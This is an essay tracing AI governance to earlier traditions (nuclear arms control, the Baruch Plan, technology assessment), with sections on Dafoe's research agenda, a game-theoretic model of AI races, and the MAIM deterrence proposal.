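# Intellectual precursors of AI governance: arms control, scientist diplomacy, technology studies and internet governance

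## What AI governance is and which traditions came before it

AI governance is the study and practice of the norms, policies, institutions and laws that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It became a separate research field between about 2016 and 2018, but the general problem is much older. Since the 1940s, physicists, military strategists, sociologists, legislators and network engineers have each had to work out how a society can limit or steer a technology it only partly understands. The founders of AI governance studied some of that earlier work closely and seem not to have used other parts.

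### The field and its name

The fullest early statement of the field is *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led a small group at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe defined the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", where "advanced" meant substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2018. He paired AI governance with AI safety. Safety researchers work on the technical question of how to build AI, while governance researchers work on the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it, including whether those people have the incentives, training and time to do it well.

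Dafoe explained in the agenda's preface that he concentrated on extreme risks partly because he was writing for people who prioritize extreme stakes. Many of them were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. His four sources of catastrophe were entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI with the wrong goals, and competition so fierce that it erodes everything else people value. Anyone who starts from these risks will look for precedents in the history of nuclear weapons before turning to consumer regulation such as food labelling.

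His later definitions are wider. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) distinguished a descriptive sense of governance, the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, from a normative sense, which also requires those processes to be effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. He kept both senses in his handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022) and stressed that governance is much more than what governments do. The wider definitions are better suited to a comparison with older traditions, because several of those traditions had little to do with catastrophe.

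People in the field first called their subject "AI strategy", a label Dafoe mentioned in a May 2018 podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). He gave much of the credit for the growing interest to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines cleverer than people, and to AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at the board game Go. Dafoe's group had almost a dozen members by then. It had grown out of Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which dates from 2015, according to *Governing AI* (2018), an article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

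The new label, "AI governance", settled during 2018. In January, in the abstract of his Stanford University talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) used "the AI governance problem" for the whole subject and "AI governance" for one of its three parts, the part about which institutions to build. In his August agenda he renamed that part "AI ideal governance", leaving "AI governance" as the name for the whole field.

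"Governance" covers things that "policy" and "regulation" leave out. In a podcast from the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe described regulation as a very small part of governance, which also includes public opinion, norms and arrangements that nobody designed. Before the term was established, the law professor Ryan Calo argued for "policy" instead in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). He argued that much writing on governance assumes that authority will or should pass from the state to other bodies. His example was the internet, where two non-governmental organisations, ICANN (which coordinates domain names) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (which writes technical standards), do work that states might have claimed. Because a handful of companies dominated AI, Calo worried that using the word "governance" would let the public's responsibilities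 pass to them unnoticed.

Calo also noted that around John F. Kennedy's election in 1960 people called for a conference on robots and labour, and later for a Federal Automation Commission, but neither came about. Calo found no hearing on AI in either house of the US Congress before 2016, when the White House published three reports on the subject.

### The older traditions

The dates below mark roughly when people began to organise around each question, which is often some years after somebody first raised it.

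| From | Tradition | What its members asked about technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Atomic energy debates, in which physicists and officials proposed "international control": an international body would own or run the dangerous parts of atomic energy | Can states hand a decisive technology to an authority above them all? |
| 1957 | The Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War | Can experts from rival states agree on a danger before their governments do? |
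| About 1960 | Arms control theory, a branch of nuclear strategy | Which limits on weapons make two enemies safer while they remain enemies? |
| 1970s | Science and technology studies (STS), the academic study of how science, technology and society shape one another | Who gets a say in a technology while its design is still open? |
| 1972 | Technology assessment, which began in earnest when the US Congress created an office for it | How can a legislature learn what a technology will do in time to act on it? |
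| 1990s | Internet governance | Who should write the rules for a network that no single state owns? |
| 2000s | Cyber norms, the rules of conduct that states discuss for operations against one another's computers | What should states forbid each other to do with tools that everyone uses? |

The traditions listed separately in the table overlapped considerably. Atomic energy, Pugwash and arms control shared a subject and some people. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, worried about a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had produced one, and later attended the first Pugwash meeting. Technology assessment and STS developed alongside each other, as internet governance and cyber norms did later.

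AI governance writers have not drawn on these traditions equally. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She judged that nuclear models dominate AI governance proposals, particularly those about global catastrophe and international security. She based this judgement on other reviews of governance proposals. Her own count does not support it on its own, because she searched only for nuclear comparisons and had no matching count for the internet or technology assessment.

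### How to trace an influence

Citations are the easiest trace of influence to count. A citation proves that an author knew of a work and thought it worth showing to readers, but not that the idea came from it, since authors often add references after they have made up their minds. A missing citation proves even less, because some ideas become so familiar that nobody credits them any longer. Sociologists of science call this obliteration by incorporation, and deterrence (preventing an attack by making retaliation certain and severe enough) is surely an example.

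An author's training shows which ideas were familiar to them. The notice for Dafoe's Stanford talk lists research on the causes of peace between liberal states and on reputation and honour as motives for war. Someone with that background would already know about strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Training is limited evidence of influence, though, because people also read outside their field and ignore much of what they were taught.

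In the agenda's acknowledgements, Dafoe thanked about forty people, among them the AI researchers Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the philosophers Bostrom and Toby Ord, the international relations scholars Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, and Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. The list is good evidence of whom he was in contact with, but it doesn't show what each person told him or whether he took the advice.

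Shared concepts can suggest that one field influenced another, but they are less useful for confirming it. One heading in the agenda groups verification, enforcement and control. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that others comply, is a staple of arms control. Two fields may use the same word because one borrowed it from the other, because both took it from a common source, or because each met the same problem and described it in the obvious way.

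Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that many in his group had read a great deal about the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and about the Acheson–Lilienthal Report behind it. People recall respectable reading more readily than the rest, but a statement like this, made while the work was going on, is about the strongest evidence of influence available.

### Borrowed, reinvented, overlooked

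An idea counts as borrowed here if AI governance writers took it from earlier work and credited it. International control is the clearest case. The interview documents the reading, and a year later Dafoe presented eleven lessons from a joint project with the historian Waqar Zaidi on the international control of powerful technology. The first was that scientists can be politically powerful. In the same slides, under a heading that contrasts scientific with policy conservatism, he quoted Szilard on a disagreement with the physicist Enrico Fermi. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

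Reinvention, which is harder to show, means that AI governance writers arrived at an idea without using the earlier work that contained it. In the Future of Life Institute's August 2018 podcast, Dafoe observed that regulation of technology often fails because the next generation of a technology is hard to foresee, and that rules may be out of date when they arrive. David Collingridge had published a similar idea in 1980, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once they are known. Dafoe did not mention him, but few people cite their sources in a podcast, so this is only a possible case of reinvention. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a later review of the field's vocabulary, names the dilemma when discussing how difficult it is to choose legal terms for a young technology. Because one writer can reinvent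 what another borrows, the label applies to a particular use of an idea rather than to the idea itself.

A writer who absorbed an idea years ago and uses it without credit produces the same text as a writer who thought of it independently. Readers can distinguish the two only by the writer's training or by testimony, and often neither is enough.

Earlier work counts as overlooked if it was relevant to the field's problems but the field's early texts made little use of it. Responsible innovation is a likely example. This framework, which its proponents set out in full in 2013, asks innovators to anticipate effects, reflect on their own aims, include other people and respond to what they learn. In the agenda, Dafoe listed two other overviews of the field, *Superintelligence* and a web page of policy resources from the Future of Life Institute. Two entries are thin evidence, and the footnotes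 matter more. However, Hatz mentions product safety law and responsible innovation as frameworks behind the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so officials were using material that many researchers had passed over.

### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

Two concepts are needed to judge how far any of the precedents applies to AI. A dual-use technology has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. Nuclear fission is the standard example, since it is used in both power plants and bombs. A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy. Dafoe gave two criteria for one in the handbook chapter: it provides a valuable input to many processes, and it makes important complementary inventions possible. Printing, steam engines, railways, electricity, motor vehicles and computers all meet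 both criteria, as does AI, which he expected to become the most complete example.

A technology can be dangerous without being broadly useful. Nuclear energy is dual-use but hardly general-purpose; in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe called it useful, though not "crucially useful". He drew two consequences for AI. First, companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with a technology that promises to improve every sector, so they give up more by holding back. Second, harmless and harmful uses of AI seem harder to separate. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report distinguished activities in the nuclear cycle that a country would hardly undertake unless it wanted a bomb, so inspectors could watch those sites and leave the rest alone. AI seems to have no such neat boundary, because people can often turn a capable system from a harmless task to a harmful one with little effort.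 In the handbook chapter, Dafoe concluded that arms control, meaning agreed or tacit limits on weapons between states that remain rivals, is especially difficult where peaceful and dangerous uses cannot be separated.

Classing AI as a general-purpose technology also makes more precedents relevant. Such technologies tend to raise growth, displace some workers and firms, provoke resistance from those who expect to lose, and become objects of rivalry between states. If AI behaves the same way, the histories of railways and computing are evidence about it, alongside the history of nuclear weapons. Dafoe recommended learning from this larger group, but warned that AI would probably transform economies and politics faster than most of its predecessors did.

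### Three disputes

How closely AI resembles a weapon is disputed. Critics whom Hatz reviewed object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not one narrow class of military hardware. Hatz replied that comparing the two can still be useful where they differ, for instance by showing that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Much depends on whether some input to AI, such as advanced computer chips, is scarce and visible enough to serve the same role in agreements on AI as uranium and plutonium do in nuclear agreements.

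People also disagree about when to act and who should decide. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Dafoe favoured leaving rules to local authorities wherever the effects of AI stay local, so that communities could experiment and compare results, but he thought most effects cross borders. His fellow guest Jessica Cussins, a policy specialist at the institute, objected to the idea that technology moves first and government catches up, because designers make political and ethical choices from the start. Calo was suspicious of the word "governance" because he wanted public authorities to have the final say.

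The remaining dispute is whether the new field made good use of earlier work. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that his work was part of the older conversation about dangerous technologies but not simply a continuation of it, because AI poses "radically different" challenges from nuclear weapons. That is a fair reason to set aside some of the nuclear literature, but a much weaker one for setting aside scholarship on computing, the internet or emerging technologies in general, because these resemble AI more closely.

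## Nuclear strategy: limiting weapons between rivals who do not trust each other

Modern arms control theory dates from about 1958 to 1962, when a group of American and British analysts lost patience with the disarmament talks of the previous decade. The United States had proposed a series of disarmament plans since 1945, beginning with the Baruch Plan, but none had succeeded, mainly because the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that Western governments thought essential. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) describes how attention then moved from general disarmament to limited measures that two governments might accept while remaining hostile.

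Two books from 1961 set out the theory. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* with the political scientist Morton Halperin. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations working in Britain, wrote *The Control of the Arms Race*. Gavin (2026) writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling and Halperin's book reached many members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

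### Common interests between enemies

Schelling and Halperin started from the claim that two enemies share interests even in their armed forces, where they seem most opposed. Both lose if a false alarm starts a war, and both waste money if each buys weapons that only cancel out the other's. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls this claim the fundamental postulate of arms control. He adds that it sounded odd in the late 1950s, when talk of interests shared with Moscow could seem soft on communism. If the claim is true, a measure that reassures the enemy can also be good military policy, and arms control belongs in defence planning.

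They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to reduce the political and economic burdens of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it occurred. Bull's list was similar but included a moral aim, because he thought preparing for war was wrong in itself. Most analysts have since put the prevention of war first. The order matters because the aims can conflict. For example, a submarine fleet that makes surprise attack pointless may cost far more than the vulnerable bombers it replaces.

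Limiting weapons does not require trust. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that hostile governments may understand each other better once both admit their distrust. He pointed to ancient despots, who kept the peace with neighbours they hated by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass.

Supporters of disarmament hold that weapons cause wars, and they measure success by how many weapons are eliminated. Arms controllers instead judge a change by whether it makes either side more inclined to attack, so they sometimes favour more weapons, or different ones. Many supporters of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors for taking this approach.

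Schelling also thought that very low numbers could be dangerous, because hiding a few extra weapons gives a side a bigger advantage when its rival has few. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one of them hides 20 more, it gains almost nothing. If each side has only ten, the same 20 hidden missiles triple the cheater's force and might decide a war.

Arms control in this sense doesn't need a treaty. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, and Schelling thought this was partly because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He saw a similar unspoken rule in how patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines. Such rules have to be simple, because two governments watching each other can settle on no tests at all but are unlikely to settle on the same list of permitted yields and altitudes.

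### The logic of a secure second strike

In a security dilemma, two states that want only safety end up arming against each other. One builds weapons for protection. The other cannot be sure of their purpose, so it assumes the worst and builds its own, which leaves both less safe. Nuclear missiles make the dilemma worse by adding what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If firing first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, even a peaceful government has a reason to fire, because it fears being attacked first.

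The arms controllers' remedy was a secure second-strike force, one with enough weapons left after an attack to make the attacker regret it. For example, two states might each have 100 missiles, each able to destroy one city. If one state fires everything at the other's launch sites and destroys 90 missiles, ten survive for retaliation, and no sane government would accept losing ten cities in exchange for victory. As long as both governments know this, neither attacks.

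Deterrence in the example depends on the ten missiles that survive an attack, and the size of the original force matters only because it affects that number. Suppose the attacker can always destroy nine in ten missiles on land but cannot find submarines. If the state doubles its land force to 200 missiles, 20 survive. If it keeps 100 missiles and moves 20 of them to submarines, 28 survive, made up of the 20 on submarines and eight of the 80 on land. The smaller force deters better and threatens the other side less.

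Schelling accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that weapons able to destroy cities but not the enemy's missiles are stabilising, because they can punish an attack without giving anyone a reason to start one. Very accurate missiles are more dangerous because they can destroy other missiles in their silos. But he warned that few weapons fit neatly into either class. A reconnaissance satellite might give a defender warning or an attacker a list of targets, and new technology could overturn the analysis by the time negotiators had agreed on a text.

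### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

If the attacker in the example also has ten interceptors, each certain to stop one missile, it can strike first, destroy 90 missiles on the ground, shoot down the ten that come back and lose no cities. If the other side had fired first with all 100 missiles, the same interceptors would have stopped ten and let 90 through. A small defence is therefore decisive for a state that strikes first, because few missiles come back, but close to useless for a state that is struck first.

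The other state can make the same calculation. Its ten surviving missiles would no longer deter an attack, so it may respond to the ten interceptors by building another 100 missiles, which would leave 20 survivors and let ten get through. Or it may plan to fire at the first sign of trouble, which is cheaper and much more dangerous. If both states have interceptors, both have this motive to fire first.

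The conclusion depends on how well the interceptors work and on what they protect. If they stop only half of the ten missiles, five still arrive, and the prospect of losing five cities may be enough to deter an attack. Defending missile silos has the opposite effect from defending cities, because more missiles survive an attack. Schelling had already mentioned this possibility in 1960.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 fits the theory well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences. Each could defend two sites, its capital and a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. Both populations stayed exposed, much like the despots' hostages. Soviet officials had thought it bizarre that a defence could be provocative, but talks with American colleagues helped persuade Soviet scientists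 that it could. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

It is less clear how far the theory caused the treaty. Gavin, a historian, concedes that strategic stability arguably provided the treaty's intellectual framework. But declassified records show that President Nixon, who signed it, wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the core of the stability argument. Few American experts thought that the Soviet defence system, Galosh, would work. On a strict reading of the theory, Galosh was barely a threat, and the United States might have done better to let Moscow waste money on it.

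The theory also fits the years after 1972 poorly. Both sides kept to the numerical limits and competed on quality, and the United States spent heavily on accuracy, speed and stealth. In the example, if better accuracy lets a first strike destroy 98 missiles instead of 90, only two survive. That weakens deterrence as much as eight perfect interceptors would, and no limit on interceptors would prevent it.

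### Weapons or politics as the cause of war

Jervis observes that any theory of arms control meant to prevent war must rest on a theory of why wars start. Mauer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, connects each of three explanations to a different policy. People who blame influence groups that profit from armaments will want disarmament, those who blame the weapons will want stability, and those who blame an aggressive state will want limits that leave it weaker.

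Schelling largely blamed the weapons, writing that the two superpowers were "trapped by our military technology". Gavin objects that this view rested on poor history. Schelling's generation took Pearl Harbor as the model of an attack out of nowhere, although the United States had made demands on Japan that both governments knew would probably lead to war. They took 1914 as the model of a war that mobilisation timetables forced on unwilling governments, but most historians now attribute it to political decisions. The Cold War's worst dispute in Europe, over West Berlin, eased through a political bargain in which the United States agreed to keep West Germany from having nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on the city.

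Gavin's objection is strong against anyone who expects technical limits to settle a political quarrel, but weaker against the case for precautions. Nuclear powers have had only a few serious crises with each other, far too few to show that accidental war is improbable enough to ignore.

Mutual deterrence also makes it harder to protect allies. If neither superpower can rationally start a nuclear war, an American threat to start one over Berlin is hard to believe, and a conventional attack on Berlin becomes less risky. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Jervis answers that nobody can be sure a small war will stay small. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which convinced Kennedy that the crisis could not safely go on.

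Schelling was willing to exploit that uncertainty. In a July 1961 memo on Berlin, he advised Kennedy to treat any nuclear use as a way to raise risk and send a message, with the destruction of the target as incidental. This advice is hard to fit with his work on stability. Gavin thinks the contradiction ran through the whole strategic community, which wanted both a safe balance with the Soviet Union and political advantages from nuclear threats. AI governance writers who take up strategic stability are using an idea that its founders never quite reconciled with their other aims.

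### Shulman's comparison with AI

Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, wrote about arms control for AI several years before AI governance became a field. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered the possibility that software as capable as skilled humans would design its own successors, faster and faster, until people had no time to deliberate or supervise. Some writers wanted regulation to slow this down. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any attempt, and a few cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons spreading. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons, since any large difference would weaken the argument from nuclear history.

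Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison around three differences. One is that a short lead could matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the four-year American monopoly did not let the United States disarm its rivals without unacceptable losses. If AI greatly speeds up research, a state only months behind could be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm it safely, even if it had nuclear weapons. In that case, no state could count on any of its missiles surviving an attack.

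They also compared the dangers of developing nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that this was extremely improbable, so no government has had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of killing everyone in order to build a decisive weapon. Governments might face that decision with advanced AI. An accident would harm all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one state, which gives each competitor a reason to neglect safety.

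The last difference they identified was in verification. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needed only skilled people and computers. They also thought that punishment might come too late, because a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion could withstand any sanctions. They concluded that controlling AI would benefit states more than controlling nuclear weapons had, but would be harder. Their point about computers has held up least well, since leading AI systems now need enormous data centres, though whether outsiders can check what happens inside them is a separate and harder question.

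### A model of the race

The 2011 text announced a game-theoretic model of the trade-off between speed and safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the full model, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and the team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

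A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$. The quantity $e$, called enmity in the paper, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

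The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is the extra risk of disaster when it would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, and therefore

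$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en} \qquad \text{if } \mu < en.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, cutting corners isn't worth it, and every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/k$, where $k = en - e + 1$, up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong teams take care. The overall risk is

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)k} \quad \text{if } \mu < k, \qquad \frac{k^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} \quad \text{if } \mu \ge k.$$

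If every team knows every capability, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, again up to 1. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to go just below a safety level of $s - \Delta$, and at that level winning is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The risk is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \quad \text{if } \mu < e, \qquad 1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \frac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} \quad \text{if } \mu \ge e.$$

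When $\mu = 2$, five teams with full enmity and no information each choose $s = 2/5$, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams, $en = \mu = 2$, so both choose complete safety. The table gives the results for all three states of knowledge.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
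| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The risk usually rises with the number of teams and always falls as enmity falls. Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, it falls slightly, from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

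The most surprising result is that complete ignorance is always safest, but knowing about rivals as well as oneself can be safer than knowing only about oneself. With two teams, $\mu = 0.5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both know everything. The abstract's statement that the danger rises the more teams know is therefore too simple.

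Schelling had argued that information could calm an arms race. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If both know the numbers, they can stop at a modest level, but a side that has to guess may build without limit. Schelling's rivals only need to avoid falling far behind, so both can be content with rough equality. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes everything, and learning that a rival is close makes it less careful. So whether more openness between AI developers would help depends largely on whether a lead of a few months is decisive.

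The percentages are not forecasts. Teams in the model cannot stay out of the race, sign an agreement or retaliate, which are the options that arms control theory is about. The paper also suggests ways to change the conditions, such as merging teams, building trust and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little. Its seven references include no work on arms control. Its methods come from game theory, which Schelling also used, so the likeness probably comes more from a common source than from direct borrowing. Shulman's earlier papers, which openly compare AI with nuclear weapons, are a better example of borrowing.

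### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and its name both come from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce AI strong enough to dominate everyone else, or AI that the rival might fail to control. If every state expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to build such AI. They thought this already described the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not any government had adopted it as a doctrine.

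Sabotage could begin with spies or insiders tampering with a model or with the factories that make its chips. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's chips or power supply could follow, with missile strikes on the data centre as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors combined this deterrence with two other policies: keeping advanced chips and capabilities away from terrorists and other dangerous users, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

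Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival finishes its AI project. This answers Shulman and Armstrong's worry that nobody could punish a state after it had won the race. MAIM also works only while AI projects are easy to damage, whereas nuclear deterrence works best when weapons are hard to destroy. The ABM Treaty left cities vulnerable by limiting missile defences. Data centres have to stay vulnerable in the same way under MAIM, so burying one under a mountain would be like building a missile defence.

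Timing is also a problem for MAIM. Schelling wanted forces that could wait out a crisis, but MAIM could reward the side that does not wait, because a government that believes its rival is weeks from success must act at once or lose its chance.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is fairly sympathetic to this kind of deterrence. It argues that mutual sabotage would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does. But it raises three objections. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. Deterrence would probably delay the most advanced AI without stopping it for good. And if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

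Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated the risk of escalation, and recommended that states make the stages of escalation clear in advance, improve their cyberattacks so that they need not resort to missiles, and build data centres far from cities. These measures resemble Schelling's advice to make limits obvious and prepare for crises beforehand, and they would probably help. The objection about delay weakens the proposal less, because the proposal is meant to stop one state from seizing a decisive lead, and delay may be enough for that. They answer the last objection by arguing that a large AI project can be disrupted in many ways, through its staff, chips, software or electricity. That may be true now, but a state that wanted to escape MAIM would work to fix those weaknesses.

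It is also hard to know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress in AI happens largely in software, and a dangerous training run may look much like a commercial one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. MAIM would have to work during that period. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to open their data centres to inspection, partly by AI systems, so that rivals could leave harmless projects alone. Without inspections that both sides trust, a government that feared a rival's project would have to tolerate it or risk attacking a harmless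 one.

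## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, and what AI scholars drew from it

Arms control theory, which aimed to stabilise the arms race, was a fallback from a bolder idea. Between 1944 and 1946, physicists and American officials had pursued international control of atomic energy, which would have prevented an arms race altogether. The United States adopted a version of this as official policy in June 1946, but the negotiations had failed by the end of the year. AI governance researchers often return to the episode because the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up.

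### From Bohr's appeals to the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, start their list of proposals with one from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling the technology. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he asked for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he didn't say how anyone would check compliance or dispose of existing weapons. Churchill thought Bohr had come close to committing a crime by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

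Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing scientific information and sending in international inspectors. In November 1945 Bush divided the process into stages. Countries would first exchange basic science, then admit inspectors and gradually reveal their materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

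The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. It came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others the physics and drafted most of the report.

The consultants judged that inspection alone would fail. Reactors and bombs draw on the same mines, materials and skills, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant has to guess what its owners intend. The consultants also thought that an agency that only policed others' work would fall behind technically and miss new dangers. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own research,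 including on weapons. Because only the Authority could run such plants, any national one would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

Governments would keep research and power stations, under licence and inspection. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope so that it would not explode. It would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would find all of them on a rival's territory if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last.

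The plan looked workable because of two technical assumptions, both of which were wrong. The consultants relied on denaturing, although they conceded that a determined country could remove the added isotope, and other scientists soon criticised them for it. They also assumed that uranium was scarce. Summerscales (2026) notes in the Los Alamos article *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium ore had proved too abundant for anyone to control all the mines.

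President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. He added swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the veto of the Security Council's permanent members on atomic matters. He left mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have withdrawn, knowing what the Soviet Union had and having given up very little itself. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its uranium supplies and of its technical progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

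Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Each plan thus required the other side to give up its main advantage first. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The talks continued long after hopes for them had faded. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the discussions stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test.

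### Why the negotiations failed

In January 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential reason for the plan's failure but did not fully explain it. He blamed the United States for negotiating through the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for calling for openness while guarding its own secrets. Wu later made a similar criticism, arguing that American negotiators relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

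Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on obstacles that better diplomacy would not have removed. The most important was a trade-off between transparency and security. To rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme, inspectors would have needed access to much of the country, but the same access would have revealed targets for American bombers. Carrying out the plan in stages raised a related problem, because any order of steps exposes one side before the other, and the two sides started from very unequal positions.

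Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to accept such risks. After August 1945 Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

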